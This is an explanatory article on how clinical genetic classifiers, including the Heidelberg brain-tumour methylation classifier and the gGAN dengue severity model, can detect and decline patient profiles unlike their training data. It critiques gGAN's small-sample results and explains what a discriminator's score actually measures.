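# How clinical genetic classifiers can decline profiles unlike their training population

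## What a genetic classifier assumes about the patient

A clinical genetic classifier is a program that assigns genetic measurements from a patient, or from a patient's tumour, to one category on a fixed list. The list may have two entries, such as mild and severe disease, or well over a hundred types of tumour. Developers usually build these programs by supervised learning. They train a model on data from patients with known diagnoses until it separates those diagnoses, then apply it to patients who have no diagnosis yet. *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics* (Duong and Solomon, 2025) is an introduction for clinicians.

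Using a genetic classifier only makes sense if the new genetic profile (the measured genetic data of one patient or tumour) is in-distribution, meaning it comes from the same population and measurement process as the training data, and if the correct answer is one of the classes the classifier can predict. Profiles from a different population, disease class or measurement process are out-of-distribution (OOD). No hospital can guarantee that these conditions hold. A classifier trained on patients from one Brazilian city will still return a prediction for a visitor from Norway, a contaminated sample or a row of random numbers.

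One safeguard is a compatibility score, which is separate from the predicted diagnosis and measures how well a profile fits the training data. When the score is too low, the system withholds the prediction, which is called abstention. In *A Semi-Supervised Generative Adversarial Network for Prediction of Genetic Disease Outcomes*, Davi and Braga-Neto (2020) built such a score into a classifier for severe dengue.

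### What goes in

People's genomes are mostly identical. A single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a position where people commonly differ by one letter, and one person's genome contains roughly four to five million SNPs. Everyone inherits two copies of each chromosome except the sex chromosomes, so a computer can store the genotype at a SNP as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies that carry a chosen letter. A SNP panel is a row of these counts. Davi and Braga-Neto's best dengue model uses only 12 SNPs.

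The allele frequency is the share of chromosomes in a population that carry the chosen version. A hundred people have 200 copies of the relevant chromosome, and if 60 of those carry the version, its frequency is 0.3. If people have children without regard to this SNP, about 9% of them will have two copies of the version (0.3 × 0.3), 42% will have one and 49% none. In a population where the frequency is 0.7, about 49% will have two copies and 9% none. Such differences build up when groups have children mostly among themselves for many generations, and geneticists call the resulting pattern population structure. Combining many SNPs can give strong evidence of where a profile comes from, although each one alone gives little.

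A polygenic score combines many SNPs into one number. Each SNP gets a weight, estimated from earlier studies, and the score is the sum of each weight times its SNP's count. With weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02 and counts of 2, 1 and 0, the score is 0.25. A clinic can then label everyone above some value "high risk". The formula produces a score for any row of zeros, ones and twos, no matter whose it is.

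Tumour classifiers often use DNA methylation instead. Methylation is a chemical mark that cells add at particular sites on the DNA, where it helps control which genes are active without changing the DNA letters. A laboratory chip called an array measures the methylated share at each site, from 0 to 1. Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018), in *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, describe the Heidelberg classifier for tumours of the central nervous system (CNS), whose version 11 uses 10,000 sites. They write that a tumour's methylation pattern probably combines traces of the cell it grew from with changes the cancer acquired later, which is why it can help identify the tumour type.

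### Why there is always an answer

A typical neural network ends by computing one raw number z for each class. The softmax function then turns these into positive shares that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

If a classifier computes raw numbers of 3 for severe dengue and 1 for mild dengue, its output is 88% severe and 12% mild. Raw numbers of −7 and −9 give the same output, because only the difference between them counts. The two percentages always add up to 100%, which leaves no share for "none of these". The 88% therefore estimates how likely severe disease is if the patient has one of the two conditions and the pattern in the training data holds for this patient.

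A classifier's output can even become more confident as patients become less like its training population. Suppose a model counts risk versions across 12 SNPs, giving each person a count from 0 to 24, and the gap between the two raw numbers is half the count, minus 5. Most training patients had between 8 and 12 risk versions, and the model gives them a probability of severe disease between 27% and 73%. A patient from a population where these versions are much more common has 20, so the gap is 5 and the output is 99.3%. That figure is an extrapolation, because nobody in the training data had a count near 20.

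The problem isn't limited to softmax. The Heidelberg classifier of 2018 was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its calibrated scores for 91 classes (82 tumour types and 9 kinds of non-tumour tissue) also add up to 1. Its developers recommend accepting a result only when a score reaches 0.9. This threshold is a form of abstention, and it catches some samples unlike the training data. For example, one sample that Capper and colleagues could not classify was probably a metastasis, a tumour that had spread from elsewhere in the body.

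A high score doesn't prove that a sample belongs to a tumour type the classifier was trained on. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) collected 33 clinical samples of tumour types outside the training data, all of which a classifier in clinical use had got wrong. On one version of the array, 11 of 27 scored above 0.9, and on a newer version 3 of 6 did. Because the study included only misclassified samples, these fractions don't measure how often this happens in practice, but they do show that a cut-off of 0.9 is not enough to exclude such samples.

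### Ambiguous and unfamiliar patients

A classifier can be on weak ground for two quite different reasons, and they call for different responses.

An ambiguous input is an in-distribution profile for which the training data support more than one answer. Capper and colleagues describe a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, that fits the training data but lies near a border between known groups. It scores 0.6 for one subclass, 0.2 for another and between 0.01 and 0.07 for four more. No single score reaches the 0.9 cut-off, but all six subclasses belong to the same family and their scores add up to 0.93, so the pathologist can report the family with confidence. For the subclass, they use a lower cut-off of 0.5, which they say they chose arbitrarily.

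In *CNS methylation classifiers may misclassify normal developing cerebellar cortex as medulloblastoma*, Cotter, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) tested normal cerebellar tissue from a baby who was born at term and died at ten days old. The autopsy had found no cancer. Version 12.8 of the Heidelberg classifier labeled the tissue as medulloblastoma, a childhood brain cancer, with a score of 0.956. The classifier has a class for normal cerebellum, but the reference samples for that class came from adults. A newborn's cerebellum has a temporary outer layer of fast-dividing cells, and researchers think this type of medulloblastoma starts in the same cell lineage. The classifier correctly labeled samples from a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old as normal tissue. An unfamiliar input like the baby's is hard to catch because nothing in the score indicates a problem.

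Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed these classifiers for tissue without a tumour. Such tissue can still reach the laboratory, for example when someone picks the wrong block or mistakes the immature layer for cancer. Not every classifier made the error, as their hospital's own classifier returned no match at the broadest level for any of the infant samples.

The two problems have separate histories. C. K. Chow, working on machine recognition of printed characters, introduced the reject option in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. His rule handles ambiguity by rejecting an input when its most probable class is not probable enough. For unfamiliar inputs, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) traces a common strategy to Christopher Bishop's work of 1994. This strategy models the density of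 the training data across the input space and flags inputs that fall where the data are sparse.

### How a patient can differ from the training data

In covariate shift, the profiles change but the relationship between profile and outcome stays the same. Suppose one version of a SNP raises the risk of severe dengue by the same amount everywhere but is twice as common in another country. The classifier will meet combinations there that were rare or absent in training. It may still do well if it learned the right rule, but it may not have, since it had few such profiles to learn from. Duong and Solomon warn that genetic datasets represent some patient groups better than others and that performance will vary accordingly. The baby's cerebellum is also an example of covariate shift if it counts as normal cerebellum with an unusual profile. If immature cerebellum counts as a separate category,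 the case is new-class shift.

New-class shift means that the patient has a disease or tumour type absent from the training labels, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong. This is a routine problem in brain tumours, because pathologists keep finding new types. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) presents version 12.8 of the Heidelberg classifier, which distinguishes 184 subclasses, compared with 91 classes in version 11. Sill and colleagues attribute the growth to newly identified tumour types, for which there was previously no correct class. Bacteria are a more extreme case. Ren and colleagues, who study programs that identify bacteria from DNA, cite estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to species still unknown. They reserve the term OOD for inputs from a class outside the known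 ones. By that definition, a patient from a new population with a familiar disease isn't OOD, so it helps to check what a paper means by the term before relying on its results.

Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift for a safeguard of this type to handle, because the link between profile and outcome changes even where the profiles look the same. Many SNPs on a panel have no effect themselves but are useful because people tend to inherit them with a nearby variant that does. In another population, the two may not be inherited together, and the same allele count then carries a different risk. Concept shift can also have a non-genetic cause. In dengue, a second infection with a different type of the virus is more dangerous than a first, so two patients with identical SNPs could have very different prospects. A compatibility score computed from the profile alone must give both patients the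 same value, so it cannot detect the difference.

A patient's profile also depends on how the laboratory handles and measures the sample. When Cotter and colleagues ran the ten-day-old's tissue on a newer version of the array, the medulloblastoma score fell from 0.956, above the cut-off, to 0.761, below it. Tralongo, Ricciardi and colleagues (2026), in *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas*, note that classifiers built for older arrays may depend on measurement sites that newer arrays lack. The Heidelberg team avoided part of this problem in version 11 by using only sites present on both arrays then in use. Capper and colleagues found DNA from another sample in about 1 case in 300, and they aim for at least 70% tumour cells because normal tissue lowers the scores.

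Missing markers cause a related problem. Davi and Braga-Neto started with 13 SNPs that an earlier study had selected for severe dengue, but dropped one because their second dataset lacked it. In a clinic, software might instead fill the gap with the training average, which is 0.6 copies per person for a version with a frequency of 0.3. The program can then run, but the substitution moves the profile towards the training population, so a foreign profile with many gaps can look more like that population than it really is.

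### Measuring a compatibility score

Suppose a hospital tests a score on 1,000 in-distribution patients and 100 OOD patients, and the score accepts 950 of the in-distribution patients and 20 of the OOD ones. Its acceptance rate, the share of in-distribution profiles accepted, is 95%. Its false acceptance rate, the share of OOD profiles accepted, is 20%. Its coverage, the share of all patients who receive a prediction, is 970 out of 1,100, or 88%.

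Coverage depends on the mix of patients. If there were 1,000 out-of-distribution patients instead of 100, and both acceptance rates stayed the same, coverage would drop to about 58% and the share of predictions made for unsuitable patients would rise from 2% to 17%. A score that did well in a trial may therefore let through many more bad predictions in a hospital with a different mix of patients.

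Coverage also depends on the cut-off and on how specific a result the clinic wants. Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024), in *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, ran version 11 of the Heidelberg classifier on tumours from 1,481 patients. At a cut-off of 0.84 on the classifier's score, 82.5% received a result, and lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would have raised that to about 95%. Among 75 children with CNS tumours in *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, the classifier matched 79% to a broad tumour group at a cut-off of 0.9, but only 59% to a specific subclass.

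The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a score's performance without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random in-distribution profile gets a higher compatibility score than a random OOD one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three in-distribution profiles score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two OOD profiles score 0.7 and 0.2, the in-distribution profile scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. A clinic has to pick one cut-off, though, and two scores with the same AUROC can have quite different error rates at the chosen cut-off.

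Papers also differ on which group they call "positive", which changes what their error rates mean. Alom and colleagues report a false positive rate of 47% at a true positive rate of 95% for one of the methods they compare, without defining which group is positive. If "positive" means in-distribution, the method accepts 95% of suitable profiles but also 47% of foreign ones. If it means OOD, the method catches 95% of foreign profiles but also declines 47% of suitable ones. The same paper also uses "false positive" for a tumour that the classifier assigned to the wrong class. "Acceptance rate" and "false acceptance rate" avoid the confusion because it is clear which group each one counts.

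## The dengue classifier that scores compatibility with its training data

Davi and Braga-Neto named their dengue classifier gGAN, for genetic generative adversarial network. They released it as a preprint in July 2020 and published it the next year at MLSP, an IEEE workshop on machine learning for signal processing. They built it mainly to cope with a shortage of patients whose genetic profile and outcome are both known. Their method trains a network to tell real profiles from synthetic ones, and they reused its output to decide which new patients the classifier should decline.

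### The earlier study of 13 SNPs

Dengue usually causes a fever that passes, but some patients develop leaking blood vessels, organ failure or shock. *Computational Intelligence applied to Human Genome Data for the Dengue Severity Prognosis* (Davi, Pastor and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to predict from patients' genes who would become severely ill. The researchers recruited 102 patients at three hospitals in Recife, in north-east Brazil, 27 with ordinary dengue fever and 75 with severe dengue. All had type 3, one of the four main types of dengue virus. The researchers measured 322 positions in genes of the innate immune system, the body's first defence against infection.

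With so few patients and so many SNPs, the researchers first had to shorten the list. They fitted a support vector machine, a model that separates two groups with a weighted sum of the inputs, then removed the inputs that contributed least and fitted it again, repeating this until 13 SNPs in 11 genes remained. The patient's age, sex and type of infection were also candidates, but all three were eliminated. The researchers then trained a small neural network with three layers of five units to predict severity from the 13 SNPs. With one input per SNP and one output, such a network has 136 adjustable numbers, more than the number of patients.

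In ten-fold cross-validation, where a model trains on nine tenths of the patients and predicts the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth has been predicted, the network was right 96% of the time. Davi and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias inflates this figure. The bias arises because data from all 102 patients were used to choose the SNPs. If none of the 322 SNPs affected dengue, about 16 would still pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance. Those 16 would also seem to work in the patients set aside for testing, because those patients' data had helped select them.

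The researchers preferred a second estimate, 86.1%, from a method called bolstered resubstitution. It tests the model on its own training patients but replaces each patient with a small cloud of similar points, so a patient close to the dividing line counts partly as an error. The estimate is therefore less optimistic, but the SNPs still came from the same patients. The journal version, *Severe Dengue Prognosis Using Human Genome Data and Machine Learning* (2019), gives essentially the same accuracy.

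The 86.1% figure combines very different results for the two groups. The network correctly classified 98.64% of severe cases, about 74 of 75, but only 51.85% of the milder ones, or 14 of 27. Labelling every patient severe would have been correct for 73.5% of them.

### Adding people with no dengue diagnosis

For gGAN, Davi and Braga-Neto combined the Recife patients with 2,504 people from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. The project sampled 26 populations in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, none of them Brazilian. Its data include no dengue outcomes, so these profiles are unlabelled. A network can learn from them which combinations of SNPs occur in people, but not which ones lead to severe disease. Training on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones is called semi-supervised learning.

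Mixing the two datasets creates a problem if a SNP is common in one and rare in the other, because the unlabelled profiles then represent the Recife patients poorly. Davi and Braga-Neto therefore filtered SNPs by allele frequency distance, the difference between a SNP's frequencies in the two datasets. A SNP with frequencies of 0.30 and 0.33 has a distance of 0.03 and is a good candidate to keep, while one with frequencies of 0.30 and 0.70 has a distance of 0.40 and is a good candidate to drop.

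Small distances are hard to measure in a group this size. The 102 patients carry 204 copies of each relevant chromosome, so a frequency of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.03 from sampling alone. A strict filter will therefore keep some SNPs and drop others partly by chance.

The filter may also discard useful predictors. *Genetic Ancestry Linked to Risk of Severe Dengue*, a 2025 news release from the Pittsburgh hospital system UPMC, reports a connection between ancestry and severe disease. If some of the responsible variants differ in frequency between populations, such a filter is likely to remove them.

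Davi and Braga-Neto compared four models. Models 1, 2 and 3 use 12, 25 and 96 SNPs. Model 4 uses 12 of the 13 SNPs from the earlier study.

### One network with two outputs

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a synthetic example, in this case a row of SNPs. The discriminator receives real and synthetic examples and learns to tell them apart. As the discriminator improves, the generator adjusts to produce examples that are harder to distinguish from real ones.

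The discriminator in gGAN has two outputs. One estimates whether a profile belongs to a patient with dengue fever or severe dengue, and the other estimates whether the profile is real or synthetic. Both outputs depend on the same network, so what it learns about human profiles from the unlabelled data could also help it predict severity.

Let s be the probability that the first output gives to the patient's true diagnosis, and r the probability of "real" from the second output. In their standard form, the losses that training tries to reduce are:

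- for a labelled patient: −log s
- for a real unlabelled profile: −log r
- for a synthetic profile: −log(1 − r)
- for the generator, on each profile it makes: −log r

If a real profile gets r = 0.9, the loss is only 0.11, while r = 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61 and causes a larger change to the network. The last two losses oppose each other, since the discriminator is trained to lower r for synthetic profiles and the generator is trained to raise it.

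Training alternates between these tasks. The discriminator trains on Recife patients, where only its diagnosis is scored, and on a mixture of 1000 Genomes and synthetic profiles, where only its real-or-synthetic answer is scored. The generator then updates, and the cycle repeats. The discriminator therefore learns about severity from the Recife patients, but its examples of "real" profiles come from 1000 Genomes.

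Semi-supervised GANs often use a single output instead. *Rare Disease Detection by Sequence Modeling with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes this version, in which "synthetic" is one more class beside the diagnoses. For dengue, such a network might return 30% dengue fever, 50% severe dengue and 20% synthetic. The more synthetic a profile looked, the less probability would remain for the two diseases. In gGAN, the two disease probabilities add up to 100% however strange the profile is, so a separate rule is needed to withhold the diagnosis.

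The system first checks the "real" output and declines to predict if it is below a threshold. Otherwise, the system reports the severity output. A profile with a very low "real" score would therefore get no prediction, even if the severity output gave a 95% probability of severe dengue.

### Results on fewer than twenty patients

The patient counts below are inferred from the preprint's accuracy percentages, which is possible because the test groups were so small.

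Model 1's accuracy rose from about 61% to 65% when it could decline patients, which fits 11 correct predictions out of 18, then 11 out of 17. Model 3's rose from about 53% to 56%, which fits 10 out of 19, then 10 out of 18. Each model improved only because it declined one patient it would have misclassified.

These improvements could easily be luck. Model 1 made 7 errors in 18 predictions, so declining one patient at random would have had a 39% chance of removing an error. For model 3, which made 9 errors in 19 predictions, the chance was 47%. If the two refusals were independent, random choice would produce both improvements about 18% of the time.

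The declined patients came from Recife, like the patients whose data trained the network on severity. Declining them may have avoided two errors, but it doesn't show that the score can identify patients from an unsuitable population. Each counts as a wrongly declined in-distribution patient by the usual standard for a compatibility score. Accepting 17 of 18 such patients gives an acceptance rate of 94%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 99.9%.

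Refusal aside, models 1, 2 and 3 were poor classifiers. All three were less accurate than a program that always answered "severe", which would be right for 73.5% of the full Recife group. The comparison is approximate because the small test groups may have had a different mix of patients. Another problem with model 3 was that it used 96 SNPs, more than the number of labelled patients available for training.

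Model 4 did much better, with 93.75% accuracy. With at most 20 patients in the test group, that figure must be 15 correct out of 16. The exact 95% confidence interval, about 70% to 99.8%, includes both the 73.5% baseline and the 86.1% from the earlier study. A rule that is right for 73.5% of patients would get at least 15 out of 16 right about 5% of the time.

Models 1 and 4 have the same number of SNPs, so the large performance gap between them probably comes more from which SNPs they use than from the GAN. Model 4's SNPs came from a search through all 102 Recife patients, including its test patients, so the selection bias that Davi and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 also applies here. The 93.75% is not an unbiased estimate of how the model would perform on new patients from Recife, let alone on patients from elsewhere.

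Some details of the preprint are inconsistent. It describes 72 labelled profiles for training and 20 for testing, which leaves 10 of the 102 patients unaccounted for. The percentages imply test groups of between 16 and 20 patients, not a fixed 20. The number of unlabelled test profiles is given as both 502 and 500, and one threshold as both 0.7 and 0.07. Even small discrepancies matter with so few patients. If model 4 was meant to have 20 test patients, its accuracy could be anywhere between 75% and 95%, depending on the results for the four missing patients.

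### Is the model "self-aware"?

Davi and Braga-Neto call the model "self-aware", meaning that it can determine whether a new profile is compatible enough with its training data for it to make a prediction. This is the paper's most interesting claim, but the experiments hardly test it.

The researchers never gave the system a profile from a population they considered incompatible, so its false acceptance rate is unknown. The 1000 Genomes data record each person's population, so they could have run a simple test, such as leaving all the East Asian profiles out of training and counting how many the finished system accepted. That would show only whether the system detects unfamiliar profiles. Testing whether it declines the patients for whom its predictions are wrong would require dengue patients from another country whose outcomes are known.

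The unlabelled test profiles don't help much either, because the network was trained on them. A discriminator can memorize individual training examples as well as learn general patterns, so a high "real" score for a profile used in training is weak evidence of how it would score a new one.

A larger difficulty is that the discriminator learned to recognize "real" profiles from 1000 Genomes data, while the severity output learned only from patients in Recife. If training went well, the discriminator should accept a patient from Finland, one of the countries 1000 Genomes sampled, even though the network had no Finnish patients from whom to learn how SNPs relate to severe dengue. It could also reject a patient from Recife whose combination of SNPs is unusual in the 1000 Genomes data, although the severity output had learned from people very much like them.

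*Robust Semi-Supervised Classification using GANs with Self-Organizing Maps* (2021) points out that earlier semi-supervised GAN methods assumed that the unlabelled data contain only the classes of interest. Whether the 1000 Genomes participants satisfy that assumption depends on what gGAN is supposed to predict. If everyone has an inherited tendency towards mild or severe dengue, every participant belongs to one of the two classes, even if they have never been infected. But the link between SNPs and this tendency could still vary between populations, and unlabelled profiles cannot reveal that.

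The best defence of gGAN's design is the frequency filter. If the two datasets have similar allele frequencies at the chosen SNPs, the 1000 Genomes profiles may be a reasonable stand-in for profiles from Recife, and both groups should receive similar compatibility scores.

The same filter weakens the safeguard. It removes the SNPs whose frequencies differ most between 1000 Genomes and Recife, which are the ones that best show that a patient comes from a different population. The more closely the filter makes the two datasets resemble each other, the less information the score can use to identify such patients.

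After filtering, a panel of 12 SNPs might still carry some information about where a person comes from. Two populations may have the same frequency at each SNP but differ in which versions people tend to inherit together, and a discriminator can learn such combinations. If the filter compares Recife with the average over all 1000 Genomes participants, it can also keep a SNP with a frequency of 0.1 in one population and 0.5 in another, because the average is close to 0.3. The experiments don't show how much information remains.

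The discriminator's only training examples of "not real" profiles came from the generator, and a patient from an unfamiliar population may not resemble those. A high "real" score shows that the discriminator did not classify the profile as generated, but it does not show that the profile is suitable for a severity prediction.

### The case for triage, and later work

Davi and Braga-Neto think the classifier could be used for triage, to help decide which patients need close attention first. Davi and colleagues made a similar case in 2018. A person's inherited SNPs don't change during an infection, so a laboratory can measure them early in the illness or before infection, and from many kinds of tissue. Many other predictors of severe dengue vary over time or depend on a clinician's judgement. During an outbreak, an early warning could help a crowded hospital choose whom to keep under observation.

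For this purpose, it makes sense to accept false alarms in order to miss few severe cases, as the earlier classifier did. The number of false alarms depends on how common severe disease is. About three quarters of the Recife patients had it, far more than would be expected among all patients who come to a clinic with dengue. If 50 of 1,000 patients were to become severely ill, a classifier with the sensitivity and specificity reported in the 2018 study would flag about 49 of them and 457 of the other 950. Only about one in ten flagged patients would develop severe dengue, and about half of all patients would be marked for close observation.

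Davi and colleagues described their research as preliminary. A hospital would need much larger trials before relying on such a tool, including trials with patients who have other types of the virus. Trials of gGAN would also have to check the refusal step, because a triage tool may be used on patients unlike those in its training data.

No independent replication of gGAN appears to have been published, and no hospital appears to have used its refusal step. In a later master's thesis at the University of Pittsburgh, *Prognosis of Dengue Hemorrhagic Fever Utilizing Human Genome Data and Machine Learning*, Toki (2022) studied 20 SNPs, including the original 13, in Brazilian dengue patients. Toki concludes in the abstract that human genetic markers alone can predict severity, but the abstract mentions neither a GAN nor a way to decline unsuitable patients.

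Some of the same researchers later applied the approach to COVID-19. *Human Genome Polymorphisms and Computational Intelligence Approach Revealed a Complex Genomic Signature* (2023) selected 12 SNPs from 296 positions in 96 Brazilian patients and controls. A support vector machine using those SNPs reached 85% accuracy, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The abstract suggests using the method to find people at high risk before they are infected, which would mean testing a much broader group than the one studied. It doesn't mention a compatibility check either.

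In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Omics Data*, Caballero Vargas and Bresolin (2026) review uses of GANs in biology with a view to livestock breeding. They describe gGAN's ability to decline incompatible profiles and repeat the 93.75% figure. They also call the test profiles "held-out", which normally means that a model was not trained on them, but gGAN's training had included these profiles without their labels.

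## What a discriminator's score measures

A discriminator learns by comparing real profiles with a second group of examples, the contrast set, which in gGAN was the generator's output. A patient's score depends as much on the contrast set as on the real data, so it is not purely a measure of how typical the patient is of the real data.

### The best possible discriminator

Suppose half the training examples are real and half come from the contrast set. Let p(x) be the frequency of profile x among the real examples and q(x) its frequency in the contrast set. On a SNP panel, p(x) is the share of people who have exactly that row of counts. For continuous measurements such as methylation, p and q are densities.

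Let D(x) be the probability of "real" that the discriminator gives to profile x. With the same losses as for gGAN, −log D(x) for a real example and −log(1 − D(x)) for a contrasting one, profile x adds an amount to the average loss that is proportional to

−p(x) log D(x) − q(x) log(1 − D(x))

To minimise this, set its derivative with respect to D(x) to zero. That gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

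D(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), the paper that introduced GANs, proves this, and *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) goes through the calculus step by step. The result also makes sense without calculus. If 3% of the real examples and 1% of the contrasting ones have a certain profile, three quarters of the training examples with that profile are real, so 0.75 is the best answer.

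The formula assumes that the network can choose its output for each profile independently. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) makes this assumption explicit in an exercise. Real networks can't do this, because they learn from a limited number of examples and changing the output for one profile also changes it for similar ones.

If there are more real examples than contrasting ones, every score goes up. With nine real examples for each contrasting one, a profile that is equally common in both groups scores 0.9 instead of 0.5. Developers can correct a score, D, by converting it to odds, D/(1 − D), and dividing by the ratio of real to contrasting examples. Here the odds and the ratio are both 9, so the corrected odds are 1, a score of 0.5. Developers can also weight the losses so that both groups count equally. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*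 that for an ideal discriminator the imbalance never changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. The imbalance does matter to a clinic that uses a fixed cut-off.

### How a rare profile can score 0.99

Rearranging the formula gives D/(1 − D) = p/q, so the score measures a ratio of two frequencies. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the optimal discriminator as "a local density-ratio object". A profile with a high score is more common in the real data than in the contrast set, but it may still be very rare in both.

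If a typical profile makes up 2% of the real examples and the generator produces it equally often, then p = q = 0.02 and its score is 0.50. A profile from a population that the training data don't cover might have p = 0.000001 and q = 0.00000001. Its score would be 0.99, because it is 100 times more common among real profiles than among synthetic ones, even though it is 20,000 times rarer in the training data than the typical profile. A cut-off anywhere between 0.50 and 0.99 would therefore decline the typical profile and accept the one from the uncovered population.

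No network could learn that 0.99 directly from data like gGAN's. Among 2,504 people, the expected number with the second profile is 0.0025, and the synthetic examples would almost certainly not include it either. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined where there are no real or synthetic examples. A trained network still returns a score there, but that score depends on how the network extends patterns it learned from other inputs. This is true of most possible inputs, because twelve SNPs allow 531,441 different rows and 2,504 people can have at most 0.5% of them.

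A further problem is that GAN training pushes the score towards 1/2. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator does best when its distribution q equals the real distribution p. The ideal discriminator then gives 1/2 to every profile that occurs in the data. A better generator therefore makes its discriminator less useful as a safeguard.

Some developers therefore try to keep the generator from succeeding. *Semi-supervised Rare Disease Detection Using Generative Adversarial Network* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) added a loss term that moves synthetic patients away from the labelled real ones. The system searched medical claims for people with an inherited blood disorder. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare conditions, was 34.2%, compared with 29.0% for the same network without a GAN and about 1.3% for guessing. The GAN improved diagnosis, but the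 researchers didn't test whether the network could recognise unsuitable patients.

### Choosing the contrast set

A discriminator's effectiveness as a safeguard depends largely on what its developers put in the contrast set, and also on how much the unsuitable profiles differ from the training data. Near OOD profiles, which might come from a newly discovered subtype of a known tumour, closely resemble the training data, while far OOD profiles are clearly different.

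Generator output requires no data collection, and training on it can help a discriminator detect combinations of SNPs that real people rarely have. But because the generator is trained to imitate the training data, its output will resemble people from other populations only by chance.

Another option is to alter real training profiles at random, for example by replacing a tenth of the SNP counts. A discriminator trained on these can learn to detect corrupted files and failed measurements. It is less likely to learn to detect a healthy visitor from another country, because that person's SNPs still occur in a natural combination.

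In the extreme case, the contrast set consists entirely of random rows. q is then the same for every possible row, so the score ranks profiles by p alone. In theory, this solves the problem in the example above. With 12 SNPs, q is about 0.0000019, so the typical profile scores 0.9999 and the stranger 0.35. In practice, real data is so easy to tell from noise that the network can succeed without learning much about the real data.

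Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this on photographs. Their in-distribution data were CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They trained separate discriminators with different contrast sets, then measured the AUROC on several kinds of unfamiliar image:

| Contrast set | Random noise | House numbers | Similar photographs, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
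| Training photographs with 10% of pixels altered | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| About 9 million varied photographs | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

The discriminator trained against noise recognised noise perfectly but was slightly worse than guessing on the near OOD photographs. It averaged 0.46 over seven kinds of image other than noise. Training against altered photographs did little better, with an average of 0.53 on the same seven. Training against random rows might work better on a panel of 12 SNPs, because it has far fewer possible inputs than a photograph, but this advantage would disappear on a panel of several hundred.

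The last row of the table is an example of outlier exposure, which means training on real examples from outside the classifier's task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues popularised the idea in 2019. In genetics, the outliers could be profiles from other populations or tumours that the classifier has no class for. This approach was clearly the best of the three on house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.9999 on new photographs from its own contrast collection, but only 0.59 on the near OOD photographs.

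Outlier exposure can also fail if the outliers differ from the training data in some irrelevant way. Bitterwolf and colleagues found it vital that no easily detected detail separates the two. For instance, if a laboratory measured all its outliers on a newer array, the discriminator could learn to recognise the array. It would then score well in testing but accept a foreign tumour measured on the older array.

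### Adding a "none of these" class

The single-output design adds "synthetic" as a class alongside the diagnoses. It works with any contrast set, and the extra class then means "none of these". For an ideal classifier, the probability of the extra class is exactly 1 − D(x), so it contains the same information as a separate discriminator.

This design also makes the overall level of the raw numbers count, which an ordinary softmax ignores. *Rare Disease Detection by Sequence Modeling with Generative Adversarial Networks* describes a version in which the extra class has a fixed raw number of 0. The probability that a profile is real then becomes

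D = Z / (Z + 1), where Z = exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)

Raw numbers of 3 and 1 for the two dengue diagnoses now give a 96% probability of "real", while −7 and −9 give 0.1%. The network can therefore give a profile a low probability of being real by lowering all its raw numbers together. It learns when to do this from the contrast set.

The compatibility score can be either D, which is 1 minus the probability of the extra class, or the highest probability among the diagnoses, which equals D multiplied by the confidence in that diagnosis. Suppose one patient gets 49.5% severe, 40.5% mild and 10% none of these, and another gets 57% severe, 3% mild and 40% none of these. The first patient has the higher D, 0.90 to 0.60, but the second has the higher top probability, 0.57 to 0.495, because the first patient's diagnosis is uncertain. The top probability can therefore be low because a patient is ambiguous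 or because they are unfamiliar, and a clinician who sees only that score can't tell which problem caused a refusal.

Bitterwolf and colleagues nevertheless recommend the second rule as the safer choice when developers don't know what to expect. With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary classifier's confidence score let through 53% of unfamiliar images, averaged over seven kinds. Adding the extra class reduced this to 19% under the first rule and 17% under the second. On the similar photographs from new categories, however, the first rule let through 72%, compared with 60% for the ordinary classifier and 55% for the second rule. Nearly all the benefit of the contrast set was on far OOD images. With 100 known categories instead of ten, the first rule did slightly better on average, letting through 31% of unfamiliar images compared with 33% for the second.

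In its original form, outlier exposure trains the classifier to split its probability equally among the known classes when the input is an outlier, without adding an extra class. A dengue classifier trained this way would ideally give an outlier 50% mild and 50% severe. It would give the same answer to a patient from Recife whose SNPs favoured neither outcome, so it could not separate the two cases even in principle. A classifier with an extra class or a separate discriminator output can separate them.

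A separate output, as in gGAN, can learn from in-distribution profiles that have no diagnosis. In a test where only 10% of the in-distribution images had labels, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a shared network with separate outputs beat the original form of outlier exposure. Sharing the network also lowered the discriminator's average false acceptance rate on CIFAR-10 from 23% to 20%.

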